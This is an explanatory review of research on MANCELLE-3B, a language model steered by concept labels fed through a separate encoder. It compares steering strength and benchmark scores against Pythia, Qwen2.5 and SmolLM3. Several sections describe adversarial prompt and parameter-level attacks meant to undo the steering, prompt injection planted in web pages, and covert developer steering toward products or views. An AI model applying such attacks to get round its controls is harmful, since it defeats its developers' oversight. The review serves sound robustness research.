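The final groups, called units, contain 7,208 features, so more than half of those that passed the quality check have no label. A typical unit combines five features, and the largest combines 176. The team inspected 150 features by hand and agreed with GPT-5.6 Luna's verdict on about 80% of them.

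A list of 844 units is much coarser than the 33,732 labels in Atlas. Castillo and colleagues hope that a developer can describe almost any concept as a combination of units, without retraining the model for each new control. That is plausible for a broad subject, but a narrow subject may have no good combination if its features were left out.

The labels on each training passage mark some units as present and some as absent, and leave out the rest. A passage about a hospital's budget might have "medical care" and "public spending" marked as present and "volcanoes" marked as absent. The numbers of present and absent labels vary at random up to 48 each, averaging about a dozen, so that the model doesn't learn to rely on a fixed number.

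The present labels are the units most active relative to their own usual range, since some units produce larger raw activations than others. The absent labels are normally a random sample of the inactive units.

### An encoder that text cannot write to

MANCELLE-3B consists of two networks with 27 layers each. The encoder reads the labels and the decoder reads and writes text. For each passage,

1. the encoder turns the labels into activations,
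2. every layer of the decoder combines information from the text so far with information from the encoder, and
3. the decoder predicts the next token.

The connection in step 2 is called cross-attention. It carries information only from the encoder to the decoder, so the decoder's input and output cannot change the encoder's activations.

An ordinary control token is part of the same sequence as the text, so a model has to learn to tell labels from words, and a prompt may contain words that imitate a label. In MANCELLE, words and labels enter through different networks, so no wording can turn part of a prompt into a label.

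This protects the labels but doesn't guarantee that the decoder will follow them, because the decoder must also read the user's text. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that a model whose output never depended on untrusted text would be useless, because it couldn't respond to its users. A prompt can't erase a label for politeness, but it might still lead the decoder to write something rude. How often this happens depends on how strongly the decoder learned in training to rely on its labels.

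Developers can also add a separate input to a finished model. *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (2026) inserts new layers that read the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and leaves the original parameters unchanged. MANCELLE's decoder, by contrast, learns to use its labels from the start of pretraining.

### Why the model learns to use the labels

The labels in training describe the passage that the model is about to predict, so they give away part of the answer. Castillo and colleagues show how this creates a reason to use them. Let $C$ be the text so far, $Y$ the next passage and $F$ its labels. The entropy $H(Y \mid C)$ is the lowest average loss that any model can reach on the passage when it knows only $C$. With the labels, the lowest possible loss is $H(Y \mid C, F)$. For a passage of $n$ tokens, a model's average loss per token satisfies

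$$n\,\bar{\mathcal{L}} = H(Y \mid C,F) + \mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid C,F)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid C,F)\big).$$

The last term is the extra loss from the model's probabilities being wrong, and it is never negative. A model that ignores the labels can't do better than $H(Y \mid C)$. The difference between the two floors is

$$I(Y;F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C,F) \ge 0,$$

which is the information that the labels contain about the passage beyond what the context already reveals. Only a model that uses the labels can get its loss below $H(Y \mid C)$.

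In an invented example, the next passage is either medical or legal and its first word is either "patient" or "client". The probability of "patient" is 0.8 in a medical passage and 0.2 in a legal one. If the context gives no hint about the subject, a model without labels has to give each word a probability of 0.5, and its average loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. A model that knows the subject has an average loss of

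$$-0.8\log 0.8 - 0.2\log 0.2 = 0.500.$$

The benefit shrinks as the context gives away more of the subject.

| Chance that the passage is medical, given the context | Lowest loss without the label | Lowest loss with the label | Benefit of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 95% | 0.539 | 0.500 | 0.039 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

In the last row, training does not reward the model for using the label, however accurate the label is. This is a problem for ordinary documents, which mostly stay on one subject. A model could learn to infer the subject from the context and use the labels only for small corrections.

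The proof concerns the best possible losses. It shows that the labels are worth using, but not that a real model will use them fully or follow them when they conflict with the context, so both have to be tested.

### Splicing documents

Castillo and colleagues made the context less reliable by cutting the training documents at 15% of the boundaries between passages and shuffling the continuations. An article about volcanoes might then continue with a page about pensions. The earlier text is misleading in such cases, and a label such as "retirement income" is the best clue to what follows. This shuffling moves the model from the lower rows of the table above towards the top one.

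The absent labels at these cuts also differ from the usual random sample. The program marks as absent the units that the original next passage would have activated much more strongly than the new passage does. The page about pensions therefore begins with labels that rule out volcanoes, lava and earthquakes, which are the topics the context suggests.

Splicing seems to have strengthened steering moderately. For comparison, the team trained a 400-million-parameter version without it. Steering at full strength was about 12% stronger in the version with splicing, which was just as fluent and had about the same general ability. The two versions were also about equally resistant to adversarial prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that splicing makes steering more robust. However, the team thinks the small models were too poor at following any instructions for that test to be informative.

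### Predicting the next labels

Nobody can supply accurate labels for a passage that doesn't exist yet, so MANCELLE also learns to predict them. At the end of each passage, an extra output estimates which units will be active in the next one. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}},$$

where the second loss measures the errors in these estimates. In ordinary use, the model finishes a passage, marks the units with the highest estimates as present and those with the lowest as absent, and writes the next passage from these labels.

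The predicted labels are there to give a developer something to edit. They don't make the model better at writing, because they depend only on the text so far and add no information to it. The lowest possible loss therefore goes back up to $H(Y \mid C)$.

Labels predicted by the decoder also bring back some of the influence that the one-way connection was meant to remove. A prompt can't change the encoder directly, but it can change the decoder's predictions about the next passage, which become labels for the encoder. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this, though they expect that doing so would require access to the model's parameters. The problem disappears if the developer sets all the labels.

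### Steering from examples or from one sentence

A developer steers MANCELLE by mixing its predicted labels with a target, a list of 844 numbers that are high for units the reply should contain and low for units it should avoid. When the steering strength is zero, the model uses only its own predictions. At full strength, it uses only the target, which stays the same throughout the reply. Castillo and colleagues obtained the target in two ways.

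When they used examples, they averaged how active each unit was on texts with the concept and subtracted the average for texts without it. A steering vector is calculated the same way, but from the model's activations.

With a description, the developer only has to write a sentence such as "terms related to loans and mortgages". A small language model turns the sentence and the description of every unit into embeddings, and the program scores each unit by how similar its embedding is to the sentence's. These scores turned out to be a poor guide to how the units behave. Their average cosine similarity to the targets obtained from examples was only 0.03, so the team trained a correction on other concepts:

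$$g = \tanh\big(r + U\,\sigma(V e)\big).$$

Here $e$ is the sentence's embedding, $r$ is the list of similarity scores, and the matrices $U$ and $V$ contain the correction. The correction is trained once and then works for any sentence. Although it raised the similarity to 0.41 on new concepts, it barely changed how strongly replies expressed the concept. It did make the replies more fluent and more relevant.

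Descriptions have to be positive. When the team described what the model should avoid, the program steered the model towards the named subject. Reversing the target for the unwanted concept worked much better, and it reduced fluency less than reversing the other methods did.

Steering has little effect at half strength and much more near full strength. On a scale from 0 to 2 for the concept, replies scored 0.27 without steering, 0.37 at half strength, 1.00 at five-sixths and 1.31 at full strength. This is probably because the program turns the mixture back into present and absent labels by picking the highest and lowest numbers, so weak steering may not change which units it picks. In practice, strong steering overrides almost everything the model would have predicted for itself.

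### Finetuning on steered conversations

MANCELLE's post-training used about 1.2 million conversations, 29% of which were examples of steering. For these, GPT-4.1 mini answered ordinary requests while working in an unrelated concept, which had to be present from the first sentence but never named. Castillo and colleagues preferred this older model to GPT-5.6 Luna because its replies changed the labels more. Two of its replies to the same request with different concepts shared 18.5% of their most active features, compared with 28% for the newer model. The team then removed the 12% of replies that changed the answer to a question with only one correct answer.

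In one published example, the model explains why Kobe beef is so expensive while steered with labels for loans and mortgages. At full strength, it calls the price "as hefty as the balance on a high-interest corporate loan" and then brings up foreclosure and debt. It also claims that Kobe beef typically comes from Argentina, but it comes from Japan. With weak steering, the model placed it in Brazil and Argentina, so the steering didn't cause the mistake. A reply can get a good steering score despite such errors.

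### Steering compared with Pythia, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3

The main comparison uses 100 concepts from AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues in which a language model scores replies for concept, relevance and fluency. Castillo and colleagues chose three open models of similar size:

- Pythia-2.8B, an older model trained on 300 billion tokens, is the closest match to MANCELLE-3B, which trained on about 500 billion. The team gave it similar post-training without the steered conversations.
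- Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B are much stronger models with over 10 trillion training tokens each. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* gives 11.2 trillion for that model, about 22 times as many as MANCELLE saw.

They also finetuned two more versions of Pythia on the steered conversations to measure the effect of these conversations alone. Each prompt included an instruction about the concept for one version, and a list of up to four of MANCELLE's units for the other. The table gives the results for each method at the strength with the highest concept score.

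| Model and method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, labels from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| MANCELLE-3B, labels from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia, prompting | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, LoRA | 0.89 | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| Pythia, difference in means | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia finetuned on steering instructions | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Pythia finetuned on lists of units | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
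| Qwen2.5-3B, prompting | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompting | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

MANCELLE expressed concepts far more strongly than Pythia did with ordinary prompting or LoRA. A steering vector also gave Pythia a high concept score, but it made the replies nonsensical. With prompting, the two stronger models had concept scores within the margin of error of MANCELLE's, and their replies were much more fluent.

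The Pythia model finetuned on steering instructions has the highest concept score. Castillo and colleagues argue that the comparison favours this model because its instructions had the same form in training and in the test, while MANCELLE was trained on labels extracted from the reply and tested with labels derived from examples or a description. That is a fair explanation, but a developer could easily use the same form of instruction in both places too, so finetuning an existing model looks like the better option for someone who only wants strong steering. The case for MANCELLE depends on how the models behave when a user resists the steering.

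The concept scores are reasonably trustworthy. Three people rated a sample of 150 replies without knowing where the replies came from. Their concept scores matched the language model's 60% of the time and one another's 54% of the time. Their fluency scores matched the language model's less often, 42% of the time, because it often gave a 1 where people gave a 2.

### Adversarial prompts

Castillo and colleagues then tried to remove the concept from each reply, without spoiling the reply, by adding text to the request. They did this for 50 of the concepts. The first three columns below come from attackers who could see only the model's replies. The last column comes from attackers who also had the model's parameters and weren't limited to real words.

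| Model and method | Concept score before | Concept score after | Share kept | Share kept against attackers with the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, labels from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% | 81% |
| MANCELLE-3B, labels from a description | 1.16 | 1.02 | 88% | 81% |
| Pythia finetuned on steering instructions | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% | 33% |
| Pythia finetuned on lists of units | 1.26 | 0.92 | 73% | 36% |
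| Qwen2.5-3B, prompting | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% | 45% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompting | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% | 34% |

The shares for Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 make prompting look more effective than it was. Even without steering, replies from these models score about 0.29 for the concept, because the judge sometimes finds traces of it by chance. The attacks lowered the scores to 0.32 and 0.24, removing practically the whole effect of the prompt. The replies also became more fluent.

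The finetuned Pythia model is much more competitive. It kept a smaller share of its score than MANCELLE did with labels from examples, but it started higher and finished higher, at 1.41 against 1.23. It was weaker against other attacks. Another method that also used only the replies defeated the steering on 21 of the 47 concepts that the Pythia model had expressed clearly beforehand, compared with 2 of 37 for MANCELLE with labels from examples and 1 of 33 with labels from a description. When attackers had the parameters, the Pythia model's score fell to 0.56, compared with 1.06 and 0.97 for MANCELLE with the two kinds of labels.

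This is good evidence that MANCELLE's steering is harder to undo through the prompt. It is less clear which part of the design makes it harder. MANCELLE and the finetuned Pythia models differ in when they learned to follow a concept, in whether the concept arrives through a separate input, and in their pretraining text. Castillo and colleagues conclude that developers can get robust control by building it in early, but a model with a separate input added only in post-training might have done as well. So might a model that learned from the same labels in pretraining but received them as ordinary tokens. Testing both would show whether learning the labels early or having a separate input matters more.

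All the attack tests used MANCELLE at full strength, where the target replaces the model's own predictions. They don't show how robust MANCELLE is at weaker settings, where a prompt can still affect some of the labels.

The attacks were also only attempts to remove concepts, mostly harmless subjects such as electrical circuits. A developer worried about abuse or weapons would need to test the opposite, whether a prompt can bring back something that the labels suppress. A model that keeps mentioning circuits when told not to may or may not be as persistent in refusing to insult someone.

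### Changes to the model's internals

Despite its separate input, MANCELLE was about as vulnerable as ordinary steering to someone who could alter the model's activations. When Castillo and colleagues altered them, MANCELLE with labels from examples lost up to 39% of its concept score while remaining reasonably fluent. Steering vectors based on the difference in means lost 51% to 65%, and the other methods lost 10% to 43%. A broader attack that wrote directly into many of MANCELLE's layers reduced its score from 1.33 to 0.38.

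Like other kinds of steering, MANCELLE's labels protect a model only while its developer runs it, because anyone who downloads the parameters can choose the labels.

### The matched 400-million-parameter models

Pythia differs from MANCELLE in its training text and many details of its design, so Castillo and colleagues also made a stricter comparison. They trained MANCELLE-400M, which has 412 million parameters, and an ordinary decoder with 399 million, using the same documents and training recipe. A second ordinary model had the same decoder as MANCELLE-400M but no encoder, which left it with 286 million parameters.

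With labels from examples, MANCELLE-400M had a concept score of 1.51. The 399-million-parameter model scored 0.93 with LoRA and 0.76 with prompting, and its replies were only slightly more fluent than MANCELLE-400M's. A steering vector raised its concept score to 1.43 but reduced its fluency to 0.05. After attacks through the prompt, MANCELLE-400M still had concept scores between 1.25 and 1.50, while the larger ordinary model scored at most 0.83. The smaller ordinary model gave similar results.

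This comparison rules out differences in the pretraining text as the explanation, but it omits the strongest rival from the larger experiment. That rival was finetuning on steered conversations paired with an instruction about the concept, which raised Pythia's score from 0.45 to 1.61. Both ordinary models in this comparison were trained on the steered replies, but apparently without such an instruction in the prompt. The result shows that MANCELLE is easier to steer than a similar model steered with standard methods, but leaves open how it compares with a similar model trained to follow steering prompts.

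### Benchmark scores and repeated data

The next table shows accuracy on two sets of school science questions (ARC), MMLU and the programming test HumanEval. Random guessing would score about 25% on every test except HumanEval.

| Model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B | 55.0% | 42.4% | 35.0% | 14.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B, finetuned | 59.6% | 41.4% | 38.6% | 15.2% |
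| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.2% | 75.2% | 57.0% | 68.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 88.6% | 75.0% | 57.6% | 67.7% |
| MANCELLE-400M | 23.4% | 24.6% | 20.8% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary model, 399 million | 35.8% | 31.4% | 30.0% | 10.4% |
| Ordinary model, 286 million | 37.4% | 27.4% | 29.0% | 11.0% |

MANCELLE-3B scored slightly below Pythia on three of the four tests. The first three tests had 500 questions each, so differences of a few points on them could be due to chance. MANCELLE-3B scored far below Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3, but they had far more training, so the gap is little evidence of the labels' effect.

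Castillo and colleagues attribute MANCELLE's worse results against Pythia to repeated data. Labelling and storing text was expensive, so MANCELLE-3B was trained on a corpus of only 54 billion tokens, repeated nearly ten times. The repetition probably did hurt, since a model learns less from text that has already appeared several times in its training.

Differences in training documents can't explain the results at 400 million parameters, because all three models trained on the same ones. MANCELLE-400M did no better than guessing on the multiple-choice tests and solved 2 of 164 programming problems, while the larger ordinary model solved 17. Even the 286-million-parameter model, which is essentially MANCELLE-400M without the encoder, did better on every test. This suggests that the design itself reduced general ability, at least in small models. The 400-million-parameter comparison is the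 clearest evidence of that reduction, as well as the best evidence for MANCELLE's stronger steering.

One possible reason is that the labels in training are too informative. An early version of MANCELLE-3B answered 92% of the MMLU questions correctly when the team gave it accurate labels for the answer it was about to write, because the labels revealed it. In normal use, the model has to rely on its own predictions of the labels, which contain no such hints. The models trained on artificial grammars had a similar problem, because they practised using labels more than predicting them.

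Another possibility is that the tests understate the model's abilities. Earlier versions often wrote a correct answer in words but failed to pick the matching letter, and the team added finetuning data to correct this. But the programming tests don't involve picking letters, and their results show the same gap.

### The cost of labelling

Labelling the 54 billion tokens took 5% to 10% of the compute budget for MANCELLE-3B, and the labelled corpus takes up 2.7 terabytes after compression. The share is this low only because training repeated the text many times. For a corpus large enough to avoid repetition, Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling would use about half as much compute as pretraining. A developer with a fixed compute budget would then have to cut training by about a third to make room for labelling.

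Several things could reduce labelling's share of the compute. A developer can label the data once and use the labels in many training runs, as noted in an online discussion of the tags used by Korbak and colleagues. The share would also fall for larger models, because the 4-billion-parameter labeller could stay the same size while pretraining compute grew. A small classifier trained to imitate the labels, like the one Guide Labs used for Atlas, would need even less compute but would add its own errors.

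### Users and developers

Control that resists the prompt is clearly good for users when the hostile text comes from someone else, such as instructions planted in a web page or email that an assistant has to read. *Heads of Security* (2026) addresses this problem by giving every token a level of trust. In its typical setting, the user's request and the developer's instructions are trusted, but the output of tools is not. MANCELLE treats the user's request, planted instructions and search results alike as text, none of which can set a label.

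The robustness scores also don't reflect this distinction. Any prompt that removes the concept counts as a successful attack, whatever the user's reason. Some of the adversarial prompts in the paper are polite requests to answer in plain language and leave out certain subjects, which a user might well make in earnest. If a bank ran MANCELLE with labels for loans, a customer who asked about Kobe beef and then asked for an answer that left out finance might get even more of it, and the test would count this as the model successfully resisting an attack.

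Users may not realise that anyone is steering the reply, because the finetuning examples worked each concept into the text without naming it. A company could use the same ability to favour its own products or a political view. Hidden prompts allow this too, but the results for Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 suggest that a user can often override a prompt by asking for something else. With concept labels, a developer's advertising would be as hard for users to override as a developer's rule against abuse.

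A service could let users choose the tone and subject while the developer fixes a few labels to guard against abuse, since steering from one sentence takes about as little compute as prompting. It could also show users which labels are active, because every unit has a description in words. The service would need a way to settle conflicts between the users' labels and the developer's. Castillo and colleagues steered only one concept at a time, so it is unknown how well MANCELLE would follow both sets together.
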